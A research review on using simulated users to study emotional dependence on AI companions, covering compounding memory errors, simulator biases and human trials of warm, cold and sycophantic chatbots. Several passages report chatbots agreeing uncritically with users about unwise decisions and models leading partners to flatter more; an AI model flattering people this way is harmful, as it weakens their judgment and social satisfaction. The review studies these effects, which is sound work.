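Consistency scores have a more serious weakness for a study of dependence. They measure whether a change follows from the recorded history, so a change that follows from a false memory in that history counts as supported. Gong and colleagues tested their judge model on six kinds of planted error, such as forgotten commitments, but none was a false memory that later events were consistent with.

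### How one remark becomes a lonely life

Suppose Dana's persona gives her two good friends at the hospital. In her second session both are on holiday, and she jokes that she has no friends this week. A compounding artifact could then develop in four steps:

1. Storage: the program writes "Dana has no friends", leaving out the joke and the words "this week".
2. Retrieval: a week later Dana mentions a free Sunday. The program retrieves the entry, and the model has her say there is nobody she could ring. The program stores that as well, so two entries now seem to agree, although the second came from the first.
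3. Summarization: after more sessions like this, a model condenses the entries into a trait. Dana is isolated and relies on the assistant for company.
4. Interpretation: the trait raises her loneliness score in every later session. After eight weeks, the researcher sees a woman who started with two friends and now has only the assistant, and concludes that the assistant displaced them.

Each of the early steps has happened in other systems. In HaluMem, Chen and colleagues found that no memory system they could inspect scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it stored. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that summaries of experience can lose the conditions under which a lesson applies, much as Dana's summary loses "this week". *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive repeated rewriting of a memory.

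Memories can also change a simulated person's behaviour about as much as a new persona can. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped either the memories or the personas of simulated people. Each kind of swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had slightly more effect.

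But errors don't always grow. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted a false statement in an assistant's reply and followed it for 12 more turns. With one of the two small models they tested, the error's effect on ordinary replies fell from 0.58 to 0.04, where 1 means it appeared in every reply. The error lasted longer in memory, especially when the program stored each exchange as a separate entry, so it can disappear from the conversation and come back when something prompts it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also treats amplification through stored errors as possible but not inevitable.

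A simple calculation shows what makes the difference. Suppose each false entry leads on average to m new ones before it drops out of use. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

total = 1 / (1 − m)

The expected number of entries is 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9, and it keeps growing if m is above 1. A mistake about Dana's bank would rarely come up again, but a mistake about her friends could come up in almost any conversation about her life. So m is probably highest for the memories that matter most in a study of dependence.

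A check could stop the artifact at any of the four steps, but the best place is before a remark becomes a trait. When the program stores a remark, there is no way to tell which of hundreds will matter, but it can easily save the exact words and the date. Only a few entries become traits, so it is practical to compare each proposed trait with the persona and the original transcripts. The program should also ignore any session in which the claim was already in the prompt, because that session isn't independent evidence. In Dana's case, this would leave a single joke as evidence.

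*RGMem* (2025) describes a related safeguard, which builds a user's profile from patterns across many facts. In its example, five correct facts about a trip to London outweigh an invented one about a weekend in Paris. This works for an isolated error, but Dana's false entry has already produced others consistent with it.

The program should also write traits from the original transcripts rather than from earlier summaries. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles without any memory. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 of them by the tenth round. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once.

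An error is harder to repair later because by then it has spread into the conversations. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting the memory removed 70% of the remaining error, correcting the dialogue removed 28%, and correcting both removed 98%. A researcher who discovers Dana's false trait in the eighth week should correct the original entry and rerun everything from the second session. If Dana keeps her friends in the rerun, the assistant did not cause her to lose them in the original run.

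### Patterns that models settle into

Even without a false memory, two models can fall into a pattern that resembles attachment. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it ended up in its own typical style, whatever the topic. These recurring end points are the attractor states.

Different models usually moved towards each other, but some moved further than others. On a scale where 0 is the model's own usual end point and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Some models also led their partners to flatter more. The paper cites an earlier Anthropic finding that, in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols.

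If Dana and the assistant thanked each other more warmly every night, a judge model might well score that as attachment. The effect could be weaker in a simulated user, who has a persona and memories of earlier sessions that the debaters lacked. Researchers can test for the effect by having a different model play Dana. If she becomes attached only when one particular model plays her, that model's habits are a likely cause.

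Simulated people may also narrow their social lives by default. Alisch and colleagues let 50 of them message whomever they liked, with no AI assistant among them, and ran the same world ten times. In every run, broad early contact shrank to a few lasting pairs within 65 hours, and the longer a pair had stayed in touch, the more likely they were to keep writing. If Dana gradually stops writing to her friends and keeps writing to the assistant, this general tendency may be the cause. A fair comparison would replace the assistant with an ordinary acquaintance and measure how many friends she loses.

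### Too active, too cheerful and too much alike

Comparisons with real people show that simulated users are biased even before errors accumulate. For *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They gave models a user's history and asked them to predict what the user did next, such as whether they liked a video or bought a product. The best model scored 44.6 out of 100. Three people who tried a sample of the tasks averaged 56.1, so the tasks are hard for humans too.

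The researchers describe the models' typical user as a "positive average person". Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, and the models overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. Real customers often sounded angry in customer-service chats, while simulated ones were mostly neutral or pleasant. The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Among real users, one person's behaviour varied 0.29 times as much between occasions as behaviour varied between people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, which made them much harder to tell apart.

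An overactive Dana would return to the assistant too often, and an overly pleasant one might never get annoyed enough to stop using it. Both errors would make dependence look more common, although constant cheerfulness could also hide distress. If simulated users lost their individual differences, it would be harder to predict which users are at risk. In these tests, the models had the user's real history before every prediction. A persistent simulated user has only a generated history, so each overly cheerful day becomes part of the history used to generate the next.

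Simulated people can become less alike over time, as six long-running agents did in *OpenLife* (2026). However, the researchers changed the agents' instructions partway through, and the measure reflected what the agents wrote about and did rather than a stable personality.

Adding statistics about real behaviour can correct one error but worsen another. In the office study by Cheng and colleagues, statistics on people's routines improved the overall pattern of activity but made each person's days too alike. In the table, 0 means no difference in how people spent their time.

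| Information given to the model | Difference from real people | Switches between activities per day | Variation between one person's days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only, personas or example days | 0.19 to 0.24 | 11 to 15 too few | 0.043 to 0.064 |
| Statistics, with or without the model's own choices | 0.010 | 32 to 38 too many | 0.018 to 0.026 |
| Real people | | 26.7 | 0.097 |

The match in the first column is close partly because the statistics came from the same days that the researchers used for the comparison. Every method produced less variation than the real days, and with the statistics, only about a fifth to a quarter of the real variation remained.

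That variation could be important evidence of dependence. Suppose the real Dana chats for ten minutes on 13 nights out of 14, but on the other night she can't stop and chats for four hours. A simulation that matches only her average would miss that night and have her chat for about 26 minutes every night.

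## Human studies lasting weeks: the dependence a simulator would have to predict

Several research groups have followed real people through weeks of conversations with chatbots, and a simulator of dependence would have to reproduce their findings. The kind of chatbot had a small effect on people's attachment and little or no effect on their wellbeing. Individuals differed from one another far more than the average results for each chatbot differed.

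### Who took part and what they did

In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without it.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to make its replies warmer, or subtracted to make them colder. At the warm end, replies expressed emotion, claimed personal experience and invited a closer relationship. At the cold end, they were formal and impersonal. The researchers set the vector's strength to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

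The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with summaries of earlier conversations. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 started the conversations, which took 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. Most topics were potentially unwise decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement might do harm. The chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

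*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI as usual during the five-week study. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and previous AI use.

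In a much longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. They did not assign anyone to a condition, so their results are correlations.

### Five different measures

| Study | Length | Measure closest to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Questionnaire on emotional dependence, and another on problematic use |
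| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Sadness each Friday that the week's conversations are over, from 0 to 100 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice compared with asking close friends and family |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Five symptoms: over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | How much the chatbot is part of daily life, use for companionship, and self-disclosure |

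These measures are not interchangeable. Chandra and colleagues also asked people whether they felt attached to the AI. Attachment rose by 61% on average in the group that talked to AI every day and by 28% in the other group, but dependence rose by about 9% in both. The attachment percentages look large partly because people started with low scores. For example, moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a 100% increase.

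At the end, 40% of the daily users agreed that they felt attached to the AI. Only 15% (13 of 89) had at least one of the five symptoms of dependence, the same share as among people who had used AI as usual (9 of 60). Many people can evidently feel attached to a chatbot without reporting withdrawal or loss of control. A simulated user with a single attachment score, like Dana's, cannot represent the difference between attachment and symptoms of dependence.

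Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one session. Some people presumably said goodbye out of politeness, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the longer or shorter study.

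A simulated user can answer the same questions on the same days as the human participants and face the same choice at the end. Having a judge model estimate dependence from the transcripts would be a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that infer psychological scores from text can give only weak, context-dependent approximations.

### What random assignment changed

Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned voice or type of conversation in the October 2025 revision of their paper. The first version, from March, had reported some differences between conditions. A simulator that reproduced those differences would have seemed accurate until the revision.

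Kirk and colleagues found that, on scales from 0 to 100, people who used a warm chatbot were 6.0 points sadder at the end of the week than people who used a cold one. They also felt 10.3 points more understood, relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more, and rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. Goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, so warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on that measure overall. A simulator in which every increase in warmth makes users more attached would therefore mispredict how users respond to the most extreme assistants.

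The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed their emotional lives relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy. People noticed the chatbot's memory, rating its recall of earlier conversations at 83.6 with summaries and 33.0 without, but memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Reproducing these small effects would be a demanding test for a simulator, because memory affects almost everything a persistent simulated user does.

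Wellbeing changed even less. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people who used warm chatbots and those who used cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who had discussed emotional matters were slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy.

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People using the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. This comparison with a neutral chatbot doesn't show whether satisfaction fell or would have been higher with no chatbot at all.

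This trial found no displacement in the sense of spending less time with friends, but it found a small effect if displacement includes finding friends less satisfying. A simulator that records only whom Dana sees would miss the small effect.

### Why heavy users may be worse off

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier finding about AI companions that cause and effect can run both ways: people turned to AI because they were lonely, and continued use could deepen their disconnection from others.

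Two simulators could reproduce the same correlation between daily use and dependence but predict different effects from reducing use. Suppose people who chat for 10 minutes more a day score 5 points higher on dependence. In simulator A, each extra 10 minutes of chatting raises dependence by 5 points. In simulator B, loneliness makes people both chat more and depend more on the chatbot, while chatting itself has no effect on dependence. If a company cuts everyone's daily use from 20 minutes to 10, A predicts that dependence will fall by 5 points and B predicts no change.

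Chandra and colleagues provide the best evidence here for choosing between A and B, because they asked one group to use AI daily. Dependence rose 0.7 percentage points less in that group than in the other, which looks more like B. But the confidence interval runs from 11.7 points less to 10.3 points more, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

Over a year, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The links were weak. One standard deviation more use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation more time with others went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives

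−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The part of the association that runs through time with other people is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The researchers measured that time in the same survey as the later chatbot use, so it is unclear whether people used chatbots more because they spent less time with others or the other way round.

### When attachment grew

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, among users of cold chatbots as well as warm ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, probably because people were about to lose access to the chatbot. A simulated user who doesn't know that the study is ending has no reason to show that jump. A simulator that produced a steady rise of 1.92 points a week would match the average without reproducing people's probable reaction to losing access.

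The difference between warm and cold chatbots appeared much earlier. It grew by 0.61 points a week for each unit of steering strength, and the warm and cold groups were 1.5 units apart on average. The gap therefore widened by about 0.9 points a week around its average of 6.0:

| End of week | Estimated gap in sadness between warm and cold chatbots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 |

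Nearly two thirds of the final gap had appeared by the end of the first week, so a simulated week might rank assistants almost as well as a simulated month. The gap in reliance between emotional and policy conversations grew similarly, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people changed whom they turned to for advice early in the study, and that the change persisted. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

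People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but less and less understood over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The chatbots, topics and questions all differed, so both results could be right for their own settings. A simulator in which closeness always grows along the same curve would fail to match at least one of them.

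Slower changes may also occur. Among the 331 people who were still using Character.AI after a year, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. That count excludes people who had stopped using it, so the remaining users could look more attached than the original group.

### How much people differed

Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at the end of the week were rising or falling.

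| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They see signals of dependency in the 23% of people who came to like the chatbot less but miss it more, by analogy with addictions in which people want something they no longer enjoy. This figure is not a rate of dependence, because people were grouped only by the direction of each trend, and a very small change could put someone in the 23%. Sadness rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two were unrelated, 28% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the 23% who did.

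Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Their figures imply rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The rate was about 27% among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot and about 18% among people who discussed policy with a cold one.

Chandra and colleagues report wide variation in how individuals' dependence changed. Among the daily users, dependence rose by 9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, judging by the paper's confidence intervals. A simulator that made every daily user 9% more dependent would match the average but be wrong about nearly everybody. However, the standard deviation was even larger, about 39 points, among people who used AI as usual, so much of the variation may be ordinary fluctuation or careless answering,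 which nobody could predict from a person's history with a chatbot.

The small average effects are also a poor guide to how any one person will respond. Social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations lower in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

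Ibrahim and colleagues found that social ties, agreeableness and earlier trust in AI advice did not significantly change the main effects, so their results do not support a simulator in which only lonely, agreeable and trusting people are affected. Previous experience with AI may be more useful to model. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, people's views of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw the unfamiliar study chatbot.

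### Targets for a simulator

| Target | Result in people | A simulation that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between assistants | 6 points out of 100 in sadness between warm and cold chatbots, with the strongest effects at moderate warmth | Nearly everyone becomes devoted to the warmest assistant |
| Spread between people | Individual changes in dependence vary by about 30 percentage points around an average of 9% | All users follow much the same course |
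| Shape over time | A gap between assistants within a week, then a rise in sadness as the study ends | Attachment climbs steadily from zero |
| Voluntary use | 108 of 439 Character.AI users had stopped after a year, and heavier early users were more likely to continue | Nobody can leave |
| Absence of an effect | No detectable difference in wellbeing between warm and cold chatbots | Every warm assistant harms its users |

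To test a simulator, researchers could give simulated users the same chatbots, schedule and questions as the human participants, then compare the results with the confidence intervals from the human data. For example, the interval for the effect of warmth on people's likelihood of seeking AI companionship is 3.2 to 8.5 points, so a simulated effect of 5 points would fit and one of 20 would not. Simulated averages also vary by chance, so researchers would need enough simulated users to make that variation small.

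A finding of no effect is a useful target for a simulator only if the human study measured the effect precisely. The interval of ±0.05 standard deviations for emotional health would rule out most simulated harms, but the interval for dependence in the study by Chandra and colleagues is so much wider that almost any simulated result would fit it. A simulator must also meet several targets together, because one in which nobody ever changes would reproduce every finding of no effect and still be useless.

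Voluntary use is the hardest target to test because most trials tell people when to chat. The simulation by Shen and colleagues similarly makes every user talk to the companion for 30 days. People may behave differently once nobody is paying them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Researchers could run the same comparison on simulated users. If Dana went back to the chatbot every night and never opened the word games, the cause might be how the model tends to portray lonely people and machines.

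### Who is missing from the results

Counting the people who dropped out could change these results considerably. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, about 50 of 199 participants, or a quarter, dropped out. Of the 149 who finished, 22 had at least one symptom of dependence. The share of all participants with a symptom would be 11% if none of those who left had one, and 36% if all of them did. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 63% of the original users did not return, so the share who had stopped using Character.AI could be anything from 9% to 72%, although the extremes are unlikely.

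The larger trials lost fewer people. About 16% of those with a chatbot left the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues before the end, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues lost even fewer. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between chatbots in either trial, which makes comparisons between the chatbots more trustworthy, although the final scores still leave out everyone who quit.

These two trials recruited adults who resembled the general population of Britain or the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. Their results therefore can't be used to check simulated children, such as those of Shen and colleagues, and they probably included very few people in a severe crisis. Chandra and colleagues deliberately recruited more people who were lonely or had mental health conditions, but their sample is too small to measure rare harms.

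None of the trials shows what happens after months of daily use. If the trend found by Kirk and colleagues continued in a straight line, the average person would go from the middle of the sadness scale to the top in about six months. That is implausible, especially since so much of the rise came in the last week, but the trial cannot show where the rise would stop.

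## Does a longer simulated history predict dependence better?

Human trials end after a few weeks, but researchers can keep a simulation going for as long as they like. Whether that improves its predictions depends on what "longer" means, because a forecast of dependence involves three lengths:

- Real history: how much information about the actual person goes into the simulated user, such as an interview or months of chats.
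- Simulated history: how many days of conversation the program generates before it measures dependence.
- Forecast horizon: how far the prediction reaches beyond the last real information.

Suppose a real Dana gives a two-hour interview on 1 March. A researcher builds a simulated Dana from it, runs 28 days of sessions, and uses the result to predict the real Dana's answers on 29 March. Here the simulated history and the horizon are both 28 days, but they don't have to match. The researcher could simulate one week and use it to estimate how Dana will feel in a month or a year. The researcher could also skip the simulation and ask the model directly how the woman in the interview will answer in a month.

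### How much real history helps

The best evidence is about the first length. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They gave a model each transcript, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's answers to surveys, games and experiments. The participants answered everything again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

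A November 2026 revision repeats the work with Claude Opus 5.5. These are its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour:

| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

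A fifth of the interview gave about three quarters of the improvement over demographics (6.7 of 9.0 points). Since the researchers removed text at random, the remaining fifth probably touched on many subjects. The first 24 minutes of an interview or the last month of someone's chats might improve predictions less.

Park and colleagues suggest that once the model has the relevant information, further details barely change its predictions. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. An interview with Dana would probably cover her divorce and her shifts. It might contain nothing about how she responds to an AI companion that is always available, because she may never have used one.

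Interviews didn't help predict behaviour in games where people shared money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with interviews and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for everybody also gave 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Dependence involves both survey-like outcomes, such as Dana's questionnaire answers, and choices, such as whether she opens the chat at two in the morning.

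The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experiments on people. Across five experiments, the median exaggeration was 5.2 times for simulations based on interviews and 8.2 times for those based on demographics, partly because simulated people in the same group were too alike. Simulated and real effect sizes still correlated strongly for the interview-based simulations, though five experiments are very few. So a simulation might rank two assistants correctly but greatly overstate the difference between them. Because the number of people a trial needs is proportional to 1 / (effect size)², a fivefold exaggeration would make a human trial planned from the simulation 25 times too small.

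Other researchers have used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people each answered about 500 questions, to build digital twins, models that predict a person's answers from their earlier ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

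*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found almost no benefit from the extra data. Twins with a person's full record scored 0.748 for accuracy and twins with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. These results may differ from the interview study's because the models had to predict different things. The twins had to predict outcomes unlike the answers in their records, and a person's future dependence on an unfamiliar chatbot is surely one of those.

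How researchers organize a person's history may matter, as well as how much of it they keep. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. With one of the two models tested, the sorted profile predicted answers better overall than an unstructured profile of the same length.

A very short history can appear sufficient when predictions are judged by accuracy, which can be high simply because most answers are the same. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins predicted how effective people would find various messages about as accurately with one to seven earlier ratings per person as with more, but measures that allow for this imbalance were less stable. In the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, 85% of people had no symptoms of dependence, so predicting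 "no symptoms" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time without identifying anyone at risk.

### What more simulated days can add

There seems to be no direct evidence for the other two lengths, because no study seems to have compared dependence in simulated users who have several weeks of history with dependence measured in real people. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses simulated users to repeat a study of reliance on AI, but relying on an AI's answers is different from needing its company.

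A longer simulated history may predict dependence better because some effects take time to appear. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent. People find the support better than they expected, so they turn to the AI again, and each choice makes the next more likely. A one-week simulation could end before this pattern develops into dependence.

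Path dependence also limits what a simulation can predict about an individual. Suppose that whenever Dana is upset, she turns either to a friend or to the assistant, and

chance of choosing the assistant = (1 + times she chose it before) / (2 + all previous times)

Her first choice has a 50% chance of being the assistant. Over the years, the share of times she chooses the assistant settles, but under this rule that share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If the real Dana has chosen the assistant on 7 of her first 10 bad nights, the best forecast of her long-run share becomes 8/12, or 0.67, and its typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.13.

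Ten simulated nights would not improve the forecast, because the program invents them from the same persona. A simulation can show what the information about Dana implies, but it can't add to that information. To predict what will happen to her, researchers may learn more from a few more days of real observation than from months of simulated ones. A long simulation is more promising for comparing assistants, because the result doesn't depend on knowing what happened to one person by chance.

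The argument against longer histories is that errors accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the number of paths a simulated user can take grows with time, which makes unrealistic ones more likely. If each week could go in three ways, eight weeks would allow 3⁸ = 6,561 histories.

An invented formula shows how the two effects might combine. Let the error of a forecast, in points, after T simulated days be

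error = 40e^(−T/10) + 0.5T

The first part is the error from slow effects that have not yet appeared, which shrinks with time. The second is the accumulated error of the simulation, which grows by half a point a day. The total is about 23 points at day 7, 15 at day 21 and 30 at day 60. The best length depends heavily on the daily rate:

| Error added per day | Day 7 | Day 21 | Day 60 | Best length |
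|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 21 | 7 | 6 | 37 days |
| 0.5 points | 23 | 15 | 30 | 21 days |
| 1 point | 27 | 26 | 60 | 14 days |

Simulators differ a lot in how fast they deteriorate. Repetition, for example, grew far more slowly each week in E2Sim than in the simpler methods. So no single length is likely to suit them all, including the 20 days after which Shen and colleagues found their risk estimates stable. The formula also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the simulator reproduces the slow effect at all. If the model always makes lonely users attached within three days, a longer simulation will not make it more realistic.

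Small errors also compound over a longer forecast. Suppose 5% of real users give up a chatbot each week, but only 1% of simulated users do. After four weeks, 81% of real users and 96% of simulated users would still be chatting, a gap that a month-long trial might barely detect. After a year, 7% of real users and 59% of simulated users would remain, so the simulation's forecast would be far too high.

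### When a different assistant produces a different user

Running the simulation for longer does not fix every problem. For example, Lin and colleagues warn that changing the assistant can also change the kind of user the model plays.

In a human trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone uses a chatbot, and the chatbot can't change participants' pasts. A model simulating a user, however, fills in the missing parts of the persona from everything in its prompt, including what the assistant has said. The model was trained on text in which people often chose their own circumstances. If the people who talk to affectionate chatbots in that text tend to be lonely, an affectionate assistant is evidence that the simulated user is lonely too.

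Suppose the model plays Dana as someone with a lonely past in 80% of runs with a warm assistant and 40% of runs with a brisk one. Suppose also that the lonely version always ends up with an attachment score of 60 and the other version with 30, whichever assistant she has. The averages are

warm: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54

brisk: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42

The warm assistant appears to add 12 points of attachment, although in this example it has no effect on anyone. In general,

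observed difference = true effect + difference caused by the change of user

The second term can be negative and hide a real effect. Adding runs only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Adding sessions could make the problem worse by giving the model more of the assistant's messages to draw on, although Lin and colleagues tested only short exchanges.

In two experiments by Lin and colleagues, simulated users asked an AI for a book or a film, and the AI presented its suggestion either favourably or unfavourably. The researchers then asked the users about fixed facts such as their race, politics and citizenship. With several models, the answers depended on how the AI had presented its suggestion. The two smallest and oldest models showed little of this effect in the film experiment. The researchers suspect that models better at inferring a coherent person from context are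 more prone to the problem, so better models may not solve it.

Their partial remedy is to run both versions, ask the simulated users for details that the persona left open, and pick one version's answer at random. They add that answer to the persona in both versions and repeat this until the fixed facts no longer differ much. Details directly relevant to the experiment work best, so the most useful ones for Dana would probably be how many close friends she has, how she copes with being alone, and whether she has grown attached to a chatbot before. Some difference can remain because no persona lists everything that matters.

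### A user who cannot come back sooner

A longer simulation also can't make up for a fixed schedule, which prevents a user who is becoming dependent from coming back sooner. Guingrich and Graziano note that earlier human trials also used fixed schedules.

A small calculation shows how much a schedule can hide. Suppose Dana's attachment starts at 0 and loses 10% of its value each day. A session adds 0.10 with assistant A and 0.12 with assistant B. On the fixed schedule, she has a session on one day in five on average. On the free schedule,

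chance of a session on a given day = 0.2 + 0.6 × attachment

The table gives her average attachment.

| Assistant and schedule | Day 7 | Day 28 | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| B, fixed | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| A, free | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| B, free | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

With the fixed schedule, the assistants look almost equally safe, and little changes after the first month. With the free schedule, a 20% difference in the effect of each session grows to a difference of about 70% in Dana's final state, and most of that difference appears after day 28. A longer simulation is therefore much more informative if the user can decide when to write.

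It is also more sensitive to the 0.6 in the formula, which nobody has measured. If that number were above about 0.83, Dana's attachment to assistant B would grow until it reached the top of the scale. Researchers can't measure the number in trials with fixed schedules. They would need records of when people choose to return to a chatbot and repeated measurements of their attachment.

### How 31 simulators compared with 451 people

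A longer simulation is a series of single conversations, so errors within one conversation matter too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both the simulators and the people played customers with the same 165 problems, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and dealt with the same AI agent.

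The researchers combined six comparisons into a score out of 100. Four cover the user's behaviour: style, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two cover how often the agent succeeded and ratings of the conversation. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

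The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of human customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that people had rated, it overestimated how human the agent seemed to them by 55% of the scale. It also overestimated how willing they were to use the agent again.

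That last error is a particular problem for a study of dependence, because a simulated user who overestimates how human an assistant seems and how much they want to return to it has two reasons to grow attached that a real person might lack. A persistent simulation can repeat the error every day.

The behaviour may be hard to correct with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a persona prompt to reflect their findings, some habits became more lifelike, but the overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT series.

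These were role-played customers in single conversations, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended social ones. Their practical advice should still apply. Researchers can compare many assistants with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of the conversations and check whether the ranking stays the same. Any human conversations used to improve a simulator should be separate from those used to test it.

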